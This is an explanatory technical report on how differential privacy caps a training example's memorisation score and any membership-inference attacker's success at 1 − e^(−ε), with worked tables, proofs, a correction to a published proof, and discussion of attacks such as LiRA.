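# How differential privacy limits memorisation and membership inference: the 1 − e^(−ε) bound

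## Differential privacy, memorisation and membership inference defined

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how far the result of an algorithm run on personal data can depend on any one record. The US standards agency NIST (2025), which has published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees, describes it as a technology that quantifies the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. The idea was first developed for published statistics such as counts and averages. It also applies to machine learning because a trained model, like a published statistic, may reveal something about the underlying data to someone who can query the model or read its weights.

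Models often fit training examples whose labels nobody could have guessed from the rest of the data, which means the training algorithm memorised those labels. An outsider can sometimes tell from a model's behaviour that a particular record was in the training set, an attack called membership inference. Differential privacy limits both, and for a guarantee of strength ε (epsilon) the limit is 1 − e^(−ε) in each case.

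### The guarantee

In this report, a learner is a randomised training algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a model. Two runs on the same dataset will usually return slightly different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. So for a fixed dataset, the learner has some probability of producing a model with a given property, such as labelling a certain photo "cat". Two datasets are neighbours if one is the other plus a single example.

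Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the definition in a revised version of the 2006 paper that introduced it. In the terms of machine learning, a learner A is ε-differentially private, or ε-DP, if

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O]

for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set O of possible models. Since S and S′ can swap places, the inequality works in both directions. Write p for the probability of some event when the example is in the training set, and q for its probability when the example is absent. Then p is at most e^ε times q, and q is at most e^ε times p.

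How much room this leaves depends heavily on ε. Take an event that happens in 1% of training runs without the example:

| ε | e^ε | Probability of the same event with the example present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | between 0.90% and 1.11% |
| 1 | 2.718 | between 0.37% and 2.72% |
| 4 | 54.6 | between 0.02% and 54.6% |

For small ε the factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 lets an event's probability change by about a tenth in either direction. At ε = 4 an event could go from happening in 1% of runs to happening in more than half of them. This is an upper limit, which a learner with ε = 4 may never reach on a real dataset.

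The probabilities in the definition come only from the learner's randomness. The definition makes no assumption about where the data came from, and it covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. The guarantee therefore holds even against an attacker who knows every other record.

A deterministic learner cannot be differentially private unless it ignores its data. If training on S always gives model M and training on S′ always gives a different model, the probability of getting M is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and no finite multiple of 0 reaches 1. The randomness of ordinary training does little to help, because it is not scaled to the influence that a single example can have. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, adds noise to mask that influence.

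Values of ε from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the papers may define neighbouring datasets differently. The 2006 definition used datasets of a fixed size, and neighbours differed in the value of one record. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, which is two steps under the add-or-remove definition. A learner that is ε-DP for adding or removing a record is therefore 2ε-DP for replacing one, as Dwork and colleagues note.

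### A survey that satisfies the definition

Social scientists had a differentially private survey technique decades before anyone defined differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues credit it to a 1965 paper by Warner and use it as their first example. A researcher wants to know how many people have done something embarrassing or illegal. Each respondent uses a private random device that tells them to answer truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise to give the opposite answer. The probability of a truthful answer is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73.1% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4.

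Neighbouring datasets here differ in one person's true answer. The researcher hears yes from that person with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) if the truth is yes and 1/(1 + e^ε) if it is no, a ratio of exactly e^ε. Everyone else's answers have the same probabilities in both cases and cancel out of the ratio, so the whole list of answers is ε-DP.

The list is still useful. Suppose ε is ln 3, about 1.1, so that people tell the truth three times out of four, and 300 of 1,000 respondents have done the thing in question. The researcher can expect 225 yeses from those 300 and 175 from the other 700, for a total of 400. Anyone who knows the rule can work backwards from 400 to 300. The estimate will typically be off by about 27 people, and this error grows with the square root of the number of respondents.

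A trusted collector could get a much more accurate total by recording the true answers and adding random noise only to their count. One person's answer changes the count by at most 1, so noise of size roughly 1/ε is enough, however many people take part. With ε = ln 3, the typical error falls from 27 to a little over 1. Private training usually works this way, with the developer holding the real data and the guarantee applying to what the developer releases.

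### The allowance δ

Most work on private training uses a weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the bound. Under this guarantee, p is at most e^ε q + δ, and q is at most e^ε p + δ. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives the usual names for the two versions, "pure" when δ is zero and "approximate" otherwise.

The allowance δ has to be very small, as an example that Dwork and colleagues use for a related purpose shows. Suppose an algorithm goes through a dataset and publishes each record in full with probability 1 in 10,000. Adding one record to the dataset changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.0001, so the algorithm satisfies the approximate definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001. On a dataset of a million people, it exposes about a hundred of them every time it runs. Pure differential privacy rules the algorithm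 out at every ε, because Alice's record can be published only if she is in the data, which makes the ratio between the probabilities of publishing it with and without her infinite. The approximate version prevents such exposures in practice only if δ is much smaller than one divided by the number of records. With δ = 10^(−8), the same algorithm would expose someone in only about one run in a hundred.

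### Computing on the model afterwards

If a model is trained with an ε-DP learner, anything computed from the model alone is also ε-DP with respect to the training data. This property is called post-processing. Compressing the model, putting it behind a query interface, or letting someone study its weights for a year therefore cannot weaken the guarantee.

To prove this, let g be any computation on the model. The result of g falls in a set T exactly when the model falls in the set of models that g maps into T, and the definition already covers every set of models. If g makes its own random choices, the argument holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and so it holds on average.

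The condition is that g does not use the training records again. If a developer trains five models and keeps the one most accurate on those records, the selection uses them again and adds to the total ε. An attacker can combine the model with newspapers, other databases and unlimited computing power without changing the factor e^ε.

### The memorisation score

People use the word "memorise" loosely about neural networks. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave it a precise meaning for labels. Let example i in the dataset S consist of an input x and a label y, and write S∖i for the dataset without that example. The memorisation score of the example is

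mem(A, S, i) = Pr[a model from A(S) gives x the label y] − Pr[a model from A(S∖i) gives x the label y].

In the shorthand above, this is p − q for one particular event, that the model gives the example its own training label.

Suppose a photo of a dog is mislabelled "ship". Models label it "ship" in 90% of training runs that include the photo and in 5% of runs that leave it out, so its score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A typical, correctly labelled photo of a ship might get its label in 99% of runs with it and 97% without it, for a score of 0.02. Models fit the second photo better than the first, but including it in training makes little difference. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5. The score is usually positive but can be negative.

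The score compares two collections of training runs, so a single trained network is not enough to determine it. Even if that network calls the dog a ship, it does not show what networks trained without the photo would have predicted. The score depends on the learner, the dataset and the example, so changing the rest of the data can change it. For example, a photo of a rare bird is likely to score high if it is the only photo of that species in the dataset, but low if there are fifty others, because the learner could have learned to label it from those.

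Measuring this score directly takes a lot of computation, because an experimenter would have to leave out each example in turn and retrain many times. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that a dataset of 50,000 examples would need millions of training runs to keep the standard deviation of the estimates below 0.1. They instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each model a random 70% of the training examples. Any one example is then in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600, and they estimated its score as how much more often the first group labels it correctly. The same 2,000 models give estimates for every example, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 according to their error formula. This method estimates a slightly different quantity, the memorisation that occurs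 when the learner has only 70% of the data.

About 32% of the ImageNet examples had an estimated memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Feldman and Zhang found that the high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical examples and outliers or mislabelled ones, while the low-scoring ones were much more typical of their class. They also compared network architectures on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, and found that the sets of memorised examples differed somewhat between architectures but were strongly correlated.

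*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) writes the memorisation score and ε-DP in the same notation. Both are defined using a dataset, the same dataset without one example, and the randomness of the learner. The score is the difference between two probabilities for one event and one dataset, whereas differential privacy bounds their ratio for all events and all datasets. A learner can therefore have low scores on every example in a particular dataset without satisfying ε-DP for any finite ε.

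### Membership inference as a game

For some datasets, the fact that someone's record is included can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about medical studies, where knowing whether someone was a patient or a healthy control can be revealing.

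Researchers describe membership inference as a game. For a fixed dataset and example, a fair coin decides whether the learner trains with or without the example. The attacker, who knows how the learner works, receives the resulting model and the example and guesses whether the example was used in training. This is a statistical test between two training sets that differ by one record, which is how *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) treats it.

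Over many rounds, the attacker's true positive rate is the share of members it correctly calls members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An attacker who says "member" in 60% of the rounds where the example was in the training set, and in 20% of the rounds where it was not, has an advantage of 0.4 and guesses right 70% of the time. In general, the advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. It is 0 for an attacker who ignores the model and 1 for an attacker who is never wrong.

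In Yeom and colleagues' version of the game, the learner first trains on a random sample from a population, and the coin then decides whether the attacker's test point comes from the training set or is a fresh draw from the population. The attacker gets the point, access to the model, the size of the training set and the population distribution. The result is an average over many examples, which an experimenter can estimate by testing many points on a single model. The game with a fixed example needs many training runs, but it can reveal that an unusual record is far more exposed than the average.

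They also chose to draw non-members from the whole population, including people in the training set. Otherwise an attacker could gain an advantage by knowing which kinds of record are common, without learning anything from the model. A "non-member" drawn this way may happen to be a real member, which keeps the highest possible advantage slightly below 1, though the gap is negligible for realistic populations.

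Two attackers with the same advantage can differ greatly in how reliable their accusations are. An attacker who labels 55% of members and 45% of non-members as members has an advantage of 0.1, but each accusation is weak evidence. An attacker who labels 10% of members and no non-members as members has the same advantage, and every accusation is correct. The false positive rate matters even more when members are rare. If 1,000 people out of a million are in a hospital's training set, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% will wrongly accuse about 10,000 people, ten times the number of members.

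## Deriving the limit from the event that the model gives the training label

Since a probability cannot exceed 1, differential privacy's limit on the ratio of p to q also limits their difference, the memorisation score. Ravikumar and colleagues prove in four lines of algebra that the score is at most 1 − e^(−ε) for any ε-DP learner, any dataset and any example in it. This theorem needs only the privacy guarantee, whereas their other theorems, about how sharply a model's loss curves around an input, need assumptions about how well the learner generalises.

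### The proof

Take a learner A that is ε-DP for adding or removing an example, a dataset S, and an example i in S with input x and label y. Gather every model that gives x the label y into one set:

R = {h : h(x) = y}

Here h is a trained model and h(x) is the label it gives to x. We can call R the reachability event, because a training run reaches R when it returns a model in R. (Ravikumar and colleagues use the same set without naming it.) R depends only on x and y, so it is the same set whether or not the example is in the training data. Adding the example changes only the probability of reaching R, from q when the learner trains on S∖i to p when it trains on S. The score is p − q.

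The definition of differential privacy covers every set of models, so it covers R:

1. p ≤ e^ε q. This is the definition, applied to R.
2. q ≥ e^(−ε) p. Divide both sides by e^ε.
3. p − q ≤ p − e^(−ε) p = (1 − e^(−ε)) p. The score is largest when q is as small as line 2 allows.
4. p − q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε). A probability cannot exceed 1, so p can be dropped.

At ε = 1, the cap on the score is 1 − 0.368 = 0.632. Suppose models trained with a certain photo give it its training label in 90% of runs. By line 2, models trained without the photo must give it that label in at least 0.9 × 0.368 = 33.1% of runs, so the score is at most 0.9 − 0.331 = 0.569.

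| ε | Cap on the memorisation score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.865 |
| 4 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.9997 |

If a label counts as memorised when its score exceeds 0.5, the cap rules out memorisation for every ε up to ln 2, about 0.69. At ε = 4 it rules out almost nothing. Applying the guarantee to the models outside R as well tightens the cap to tanh(ε/2), which is 0.462 at ε = 1.

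The guarantee works in both directions, so exchanging p and q in the same four lines shows that q − p is also at most 1 − e^(−ε). A score therefore cannot be lower than −(1 − e^(−ε)).

The theorem also limits how much more accurate a learner can be, on average, on its training data than on new data. Feldman shows that the score, averaged over the examples in a randomly drawn dataset, equals the expected gap between the two accuracies (strictly, the accuracy on new data is that of models trained on one example fewer). If every score is at most 1 − e^(−ε), the expected gap is too. With ε = 0.1, a learner's expected accuracy is therefore at most 9.5 percentage points higher on its training examples than on new ones. A learner that averages 100% on its training data and 75% on new data cannot be ε-DP for any ε below about 0.29.

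Measured probabilities for a single example can give a stronger lower bound on ε than the score alone. The mislabelled photo of a dog in the earlier example had p = 0.90 and q = 0.05, for a score of 0.85. The score alone implies that ε is at least −ln(0.15), about 1.90. Line 1 uses both probabilities and implies that ε is at least ln(0.90/0.05), about 2.89. Using the difference between p and q instead of their ratio loses information, and the loss is greatest when q is small.

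### Labels that are unlikely without the example

Subtracting q from both sides of line 1 gives a companion limit:

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) q

This limit falls as q falls. At ε = 1, if models trained without the example give its label in 1% of runs, the example's score is at most 1.718 × 0.01 = 0.017, far below the general cap of 0.632.

The companion form is the stricter of the two whenever q is less than e^(−ε). Above that value, line 1 no longer restricts p at all, and the score cannot exceed 1 − q simply because p cannot exceed 1. For ε = 1:

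| Probability of the label without the example (q) | Highest p that line 1 allows | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.544 | 0.344 |
| 0.368 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

So 0.632 corresponds to a label that models would give in about 37% of runs even without training on the example. Mislabelled and very unusual examples, which models tend to memorise, usually have a much smaller q, so the guarantee for them is much stronger than the general cap suggests.

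How much this helps depends on the number of plausible labels. If a learner without the example would guess evenly among k labels, then q = 1/k and line 1 restricts p only when ε is below ln k, which is about 2.3 for ten labels and 6.9 for a thousand. For a label with q = 0.001, line 1 limits p to 0.055 at ε = 4, where the general cap is 0.982. At ε = 8, line 1 no longer restricts p.

### A misstep in the published proof

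Ravikumar and colleagues reach the theorem by a different route, which contains an invalid step. They first derive the companion form, p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) q. They then correctly observe that q ≥ e^(−ε) p, and replace q in the companion form with e^(−ε) p to get the theorem's bound, (e^ε − 1) e^(−ε) p = (1 − e^(−ε)) p. This replacement does not follow, because it can make the right-hand side smaller, and p − q need not be below the smaller value just because it is below the original one.

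This substitution is invalid because e^(−ε) p is the smallest value q can take, and in an upper limit q may be replaced only by something at least as large as q. For example, suppose Ann spends at most twice what Bob spends, and Bob spends at least £10. Ann could still spend more than £20, because Bob might spend £50 and Ann £80.

The same thing happens with the probabilities. Let ε = 1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. The companion form limits the score to 0.859. Replacing q with its minimum value, 0.331, gives a stricter limit of 0.569. The real score, 0.4, is within the stricter limit, but the companion form does not justify the substitution.

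The theorem is still correct. Substituting the lower limit on q directly into p − q is valid because q has a minus sign there, and it gives the same expression, (1 − e^(−ε)) p. The companion form is also valid, but the proof does not need it. The 2024 conference version of the paper keeps the misstep, although Ravikumar and colleagues renumbered an equation there, which corrected the reference given for the lower limit on q.

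### Adding δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, line 1 becomes p ≤ e^ε q + δ. The rest of the proof goes through with one extra term. Rearranging gives q ≥ e^(−ε) (p − δ), and subtracting that from p gives

p − q ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) p + δ e^(−ε) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) + δ e^(−ε)

The companion form becomes p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) q + δ. When ε = 1, setting δ = 10^(−5) raises the general cap from 0.632121 to 0.632124, a change too small to notice in a measured score.

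Ravikumar and colleagues describe the extension differently, remarking that their theorem holds for an (ε, δ)-DP learner with probability 1 − δ. But once the learner, the dataset and the example are chosen, the memorisation score is a fixed number. Both p and q already average over the learner's randomness, so nothing random remains for a probability of 1 − δ to refer to.

For example, suppose a learner ignores its data in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and returns a model that labels everything "cat". In the remaining run it returns a lookup table, which gives the training label for every input in the training data and "cat" for everything else. One example can affect the result only in that one run, so the learner satisfies the approximate definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001. A photo labelled "ship" has p = 0.0001 and q = 0, so its score is 0.0001. Without δ, the theorem would cap the score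 at 1 − e^0 = 0. The score exceeds that cap whichever model a particular run returns, because the score is a property of the learner. The corrected cap is 0.0001, equal to the score.

The remark probably comes from a common informal reading of δ as the chance that the guarantee fails. This reading has some basis, because a learner is (ε, δ)-DP if the ratio between the two probabilities is at most e^ε for every model except some that the learner returns with probability at most δ. But that probability is over the models a training run can return, whereas the score is a property of the learner, so δ has to enter the limit on the score as an added term.

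### Feldman's earlier version

Feldman linked privacy to the score before the 2024 theorem. In the paper that defined the score, he calls a learner γ-memorisation limited if no example in any dataset has a score above γ, and remarks that a private learner is memorisation limited with γ = e^ε − 1 + δ. This is the companion form with q set to its largest possible value, 1. In *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) name his paper as one of two that had already given concrete limits.

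The two limits are close when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, Feldman's γ is 0.105 and the 2024 cap is 0.095, but at ε = 0.5 they are 0.649 and 0.393. Once ε passes ln 2, Feldman's γ is above 1 and no longer limits anything, because no score can exceed 1. The main improvement in the 2024 cap is that it stays below 1 at every ε.

Feldman also proves a sharper bound that depends on how predictable the label is. Let r be the probability of the most likely label for x, given everything else in the dataset. If the label is drawn at random from this distribution and used in training, the probability that a private model gives x its training label is at most e^ε r + δ. With ten equally likely labels and a negligible δ, the model fits the label at most 27% of the time when ε = 1, which matches the table above for q = 0.1. When ε = ln 6, it fits the label at most 60% of the time, 50 points better than guessing,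 so Feldman treats ε = ln 6 as equivalent to a score limit of 0.5 in such a ten-class problem.

These results use a weaker privacy condition than the one used so far. Feldman assumes only label privacy in predictions, which means that the two datasets contain the same inputs and differ in one label, and the guarantee covers only the model's answer on any one fixed input. This is enough for his sharper result, which compares two labels for the same input. His remark about γ, taken literally, needs a stronger condition. Suppose a learner ignores labels and returns a model that predicts "ship" for every input in the training data and "cat" for every other input. Changing a label has no effect on the model, so the learner has perfect label privacy. But a photo labelled "ship" has a score of 1, because removing it changes the model's answer from "ship" to "cat". The remark is correct if the learner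 is also private with respect to removing the example.

If a paper states its ε for replacing a record, the guarantee compares datasets of the same size. That guarantee alone does not limit a score that compares a dataset with a smaller one. The usual remedy is to define the score by replacement too. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) define it by swapping the example for a random one from the same population, and their limits use the ε for replacement.

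### Other events

The four lines never use the fact that R concerns the example's own label. They need only a set of models, and the same set in both cases. Any event that fits this description obeys the same cap, and its companion form too. Some possibilities:

- The loss on the example is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.1.
- The model gives some other input a particular label. Usynin and colleagues use the term cross-influence for the effect of one training example on the prediction for a different one, and the cap applies to this as well.
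- A bank's model turns down Alice's loan application. Including Alice's record in the training data can raise or lower the chance of this by at most 1 − e^(−ε).

The definition of differential privacy compares the probabilities of the same set of models under two datasets. An event such as "the model fits all of its own training data" does not qualify, because it refers to a larger set of models when the example is left out of the data.

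If training is ε-DP, the text from running the model once on a given prompt is also ε-DP by post-processing, even though generation is itself random. Suppose a model trained without a certain email would produce a sentence from it with probability one in a million. With the email in the data and ε = 1, that probability is at most 2.7 in a million. For an (ε, δ) guarantee with δ = 10^(−5), the limit rises to 12.7 in a million, of which 10 comes from δ. A δ too small to visibly change the cap on a label can therefore matter a good deal for an event that is very rare without the example.

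Che and colleagues prove a version of the limit for any numerical score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct label. For any threshold t, "the score is above t" is an event, so adding the example can raise its probability by at most 1 − e^(−ε). The average score equals the average of these probabilities over all t from 0 to 1, so it obeys the same limit. For a loss between 0 and L, the limit becomes L(1 − e^(−ε)). Ravikumar and colleagues prove this for the average loss on new data, improving on an earlier limit of L(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1 the earlier limit is 1.718L, which is uninformative because a loss between 0 and L can't change by more than L.

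The usual training loss for classifiers and language models is the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as that probability approaches zero. Che and colleagues show that the cap fails for such scores, using a construction based on the randomised survey technique. Suppose a learner can return only two models. Model G gives a planted sentence a probability of 0.5, and model B gives it a tiny probability s. With the sentence in the training data, the learner returns G in 73.1% of runs and B in the rest. Without it, the percentages are reversed, which makes the learner 1-DP, as in the survey.

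Including the sentence lowers the average log-loss by 0.462 × ln(0.5/s), which is about 10 for s = 10^(−10) and about 106 for s = 10^(−100). This reduction grows without bound as s shrinks, while ε stays at 1. The cap still applies to the chance that the loss falls below any given threshold. If the developer cuts the loss off at a maximum M, the cap multiplied by M applies to the average loss.

### Models that give a probability density

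Some models learn a whole distribution of data rather than labels. A model trained on photographs may give every possible image a probability density, with high values for images that resemble the training data. Such a model has no label to memorise. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, adapt Feldman's score by asking how much denser the model is at a training image because that image was in the data. They average the density at the image over many training runs, once with the image and once without, and take the difference of the logarithms:

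M = ln(average density with the image) − ln(average density without it)

A score of 10 means that the average density is e^10, or about 22,000, times higher when the image is in the training data.

If the learner is ε-DP, M is at most ε. Van den Burg and Williams derive this by applying the privacy inequality to the set that contains only the image. For continuous data a single point has probability zero, so the argument strictly needs a small region around the image. The chance that a sample from the model lands in that region can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. Dividing by the region's size and shrinking the region gives the same bound for the density, and taking the logarithm gives ε.

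This is consistent with the failure of the cap for log-loss, because Van den Burg and Williams average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, not after. For the learner with models G and B, the average probability of the sentence is about 0.366 with it in the data and 0.134 without it. The logarithm of their ratio is 1, exactly ε, however small s becomes.

Scores in models trained without privacy can be far above any useful ε. Van den Burg and Williams trained variational autoencoders, a kind of neural network that learns a distribution, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The scores ran from about −180 to about 900, with a median of 97. Scores can be this large partly because each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and small changes in density add up across them. The median is only about 0.03 per number. A guarantee of ε = 8 would bring the highest score down to 8 or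 less, a severe restriction on this kind of model. However, as van den Burg and Williams point out, a learner whose highest score on one dataset is ε need not be ε-DP.

The limit on M also depends on δ being exactly zero, and most private training gives only an (ε, δ) guarantee. The density at one image can be so small that δ exceeds the other terms in the inequality. For example, a learner could ignore its data except in one run in 100,000, when it returns a model with an extremely narrow spike of density at every training image. This learner satisfies the (ε, δ) definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10^(−5), yet making the spikes narrower raises M without limit.

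## From memorisation to membership: a limit on every attacker

An attacker who studies a model and answers "member" or "non-member" is sorting models into two groups. Fix the learner, the target example and all the other training records, and let T be the set of models that lead the attacker to answer "member". The attacker's true positive rate is the probability that training with the target returns a model in T. The false positive rate is the probability that training without it does. These are p and q for the event T, so the definition of differential privacy gives

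true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, credit this inequality to a 2013 paper by Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use it as the definition of differential privacy, so that a learner is ε-DP if the ratio of the two rates lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every possible attack. The two definitions agree because every set of models is the T of some attacker. The inequality also holds for an attacker who flips coins, because such an attacker picks one of these sets at random and the inequality holds for each set.

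The argument holds however the attacker chose T, so neither computing power nor knowledge of the other records lets the attacker exceed the bound. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's complete record and the target's attributes, but not whether the target is in the data. For an attacker who knows less, the two rates are averages over the datasets that might have been used. The inequality still holds after this averaging, provided that the other records do not depend on whether the target took part.

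Knowledge about the target's own participation is different. If the attacker saw Alice walk into the clinic, noise in training can't erase that knowledge. It is part of the attacker's starting odds, and differential privacy limits how far the model can move those odds.

### The attacker who checks the label

The simplest attacker asks the model to label the example and answers "member" if the label matches the one in the training data. T is then the reachability event R, the true positive rate is p, the false positive rate is q, and the advantage equals the memorisation score. For the dog mislabelled "ship", the advantage is 0.85.

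The two quantities match only if the non-member case is the same dataset without the example. Yeom and colleagues instead draw the non-member fresh from the population, and they prove that the label-checking attacker's advantage in this game equals the learner's generalisation gap. If a classifier gets 100% of its training examples right and 75% of new ones, the attacker's advantage is 0.25. The game averages over examples, so this agrees with Feldman's result that the average memorisation score equals the same gap (up to one training example).

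Low memorisation scores protect against this one attacker but may not protect against others. Yeom and colleagues show this with a learner and an attacker who collude by sharing k secret keys. For each training example and each key, the learner computes a scrambled input and a scrambled label from the example, and trains the model to return that label on that input. The attacker recomputes the scrambled inputs for a target and checks the model's answers. Members always pass, while with ten labels a non-member passes by luck with probability 10^(−k), or one in a million for six keys. The model behaves almost as before on ordinary inputs, so its accuracy on training data and new data looks normal. Yeom and colleagues trained convolutional networks in a similar way and recovered membership with very little loss in the networks' accuracy.

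Differential privacy rules this out because its guarantee holds for every T. The colluding attacker has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 10^(−k), and pure ε-DP allows that ratio only if ε is at least k ln 10, which is about 13.8 for six keys. If a developer runs an ε-DP learner and then plants the scrambled inputs, the guarantee doesn't cover the planting, because that step uses the records again.

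### Limits on the advantage

Yeom and colleagues also gave an early limit on the advantage of any attacker, e^ε − 1. Their proof compares the probability of each possible model under two training sets that differ in one record. These probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so the difference between them is at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller one. Adding up these differences over the models in T gives at most e^ε − 1. This is the companion form with q set to 1, like Feldman's γ, so it too gives no limit once ε passes 0.69.

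Erlingsson and colleagues replaced the earlier bound with 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε). Their short proof applies the same steps that cap the memorisation score to the two rates. It appeared five years before the 2024 memorisation theorem.

The ε to use in either limit depends on the game. A fresh non-member leaves the size of the training set unchanged, so the ε for replacing a record applies. When the learner instead includes or leaves out a fixed example, the ε for adding or removing a record applies directly.

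Erlingsson and colleagues also use the limit to find a lower bound on ε. If an attack has advantage a, the learner's true ε must be at least ln((1 − δ)/(1 − a)). They trained a logistic regression model with a proven ε of 10 on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack found 7.8% of members. Its advantage was therefore 0.028, and the formula shows that ε is at least 0.028. The ratio of the two rates, 1.56, gives a stronger bound, as it did for the memorisation score: by the original inequality, ε is at least 0.44.

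Such tests also need members and non-members from the same population. Erlingsson and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every training image starts with a 0 pixel and every test image with a 1. An attacker could separate the two groups perfectly without looking at the model, and anyone relying on the test would wrongly blame the training.

### Attackers who rarely accuse anyone

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that average success is the wrong measure for privacy, because attackers with the same advantage can differ widely in reliability. They compare two imaginary attacks that are both right 50.05% of the time overall. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each user.

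Differential privacy distinguishes the two attacks because its limit applies to each user individually. An attack that identifies even one user with certainty has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 for that user, which no finite ε allows when δ is zero. The second attack is possible against a learner with an ε of only 0.002.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem in a real attack. They trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, reaching 92% accuracy on new images, and attacked it by answering "member" when the model's loss on an image was low. The attack was right about 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, were members, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found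 no members.

They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The inequality limits this number directly:

| False positive rate | Most members found, ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 29.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.74% | 5.5% | no limit |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 54.6% | no limit |
| 10% | 27.2% | 73.9% | no limit | no limit |

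"No limit" means that e^ε times the false positive rate exceeds 100%. The guarantee's other direction still applies there, but at ε = 8 and a false positive rate of 0.1% it only limits the attacker's true positive rate to 99.97%. A δ of 10^(−5) would add 0.001 percentage points to every entry.

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can find at most 0.27% of members. The cap on the advantage alone would allow 63.3%. At ε = 4 and the same false positive rate, the inequality allows 5.5%. At ε = 8, it restricts only attackers whose false positive rate is below 0.034%.

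This gap between the two kinds of limit matters in designing private training. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) chooses the noise so that no attacker's advantage exceeds 0.10. That limit alone would let an attacker find up to 10.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A sharper limit that uses the details of the training method lowers this maximum to 0.92%. *DIME* (2026), a study of attacks on image generators, uses the general inequality, which limits the true positive rate to 0.01e^ε + δ at a false positive rate of 1%.

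### The probability that an accusation is right

Suppose an attacker answers "member" about Alice. How likely is it that Alice's record was in the data? The answer depends on how likely it was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. It is easiest to work with odds, the probability that Alice is a member divided by the probability that Alice is not. By Bayes' rule, an accusation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. With δ = 0 this ratio is at most e^ε, so

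odds after the accusation ≤ e^ε × odds before it

At ε = 1, if the prior probability that Alice is a member is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and can rise to at most 2.718 to 1, a probability of 73.1%. If the prior is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 and can rise to at most 2.718 to 99, which is 2.7%. At ε = 4, the same two priors can rise to at most 98.2% and 35.5%.

| Prior | Highest probability after an accusation, ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
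|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 5.2% | 74.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 35.5% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 45.1% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.97% |

The odds can also fall by at most a factor of e^ε, so at ε = 1 no attacker who starts with a prior of 50% can end up below 26.9%.

These limits apply to what an attacker can conclude from a single model, as well as to the average over many accusations. For a given false positive rate, the best possible attack labels an example a member when the model is much more probable with the example in the data than without it. Carlini and colleagues built their attack, LiRA, on this principle. It trains many models with and without an example, estimates the distribution of the example's loss in each case, and compares the two likelihoods. At low false positive rates, it found ten times as many members as earlier attacks.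 Under ε-DP, the true ratio of the two probabilities is at most e^ε for every model the learner can return, so even a perfect version of this attack could not multiply the odds of membership by more than e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) derives the odds limit in this way for an ideal attacker and any prior.

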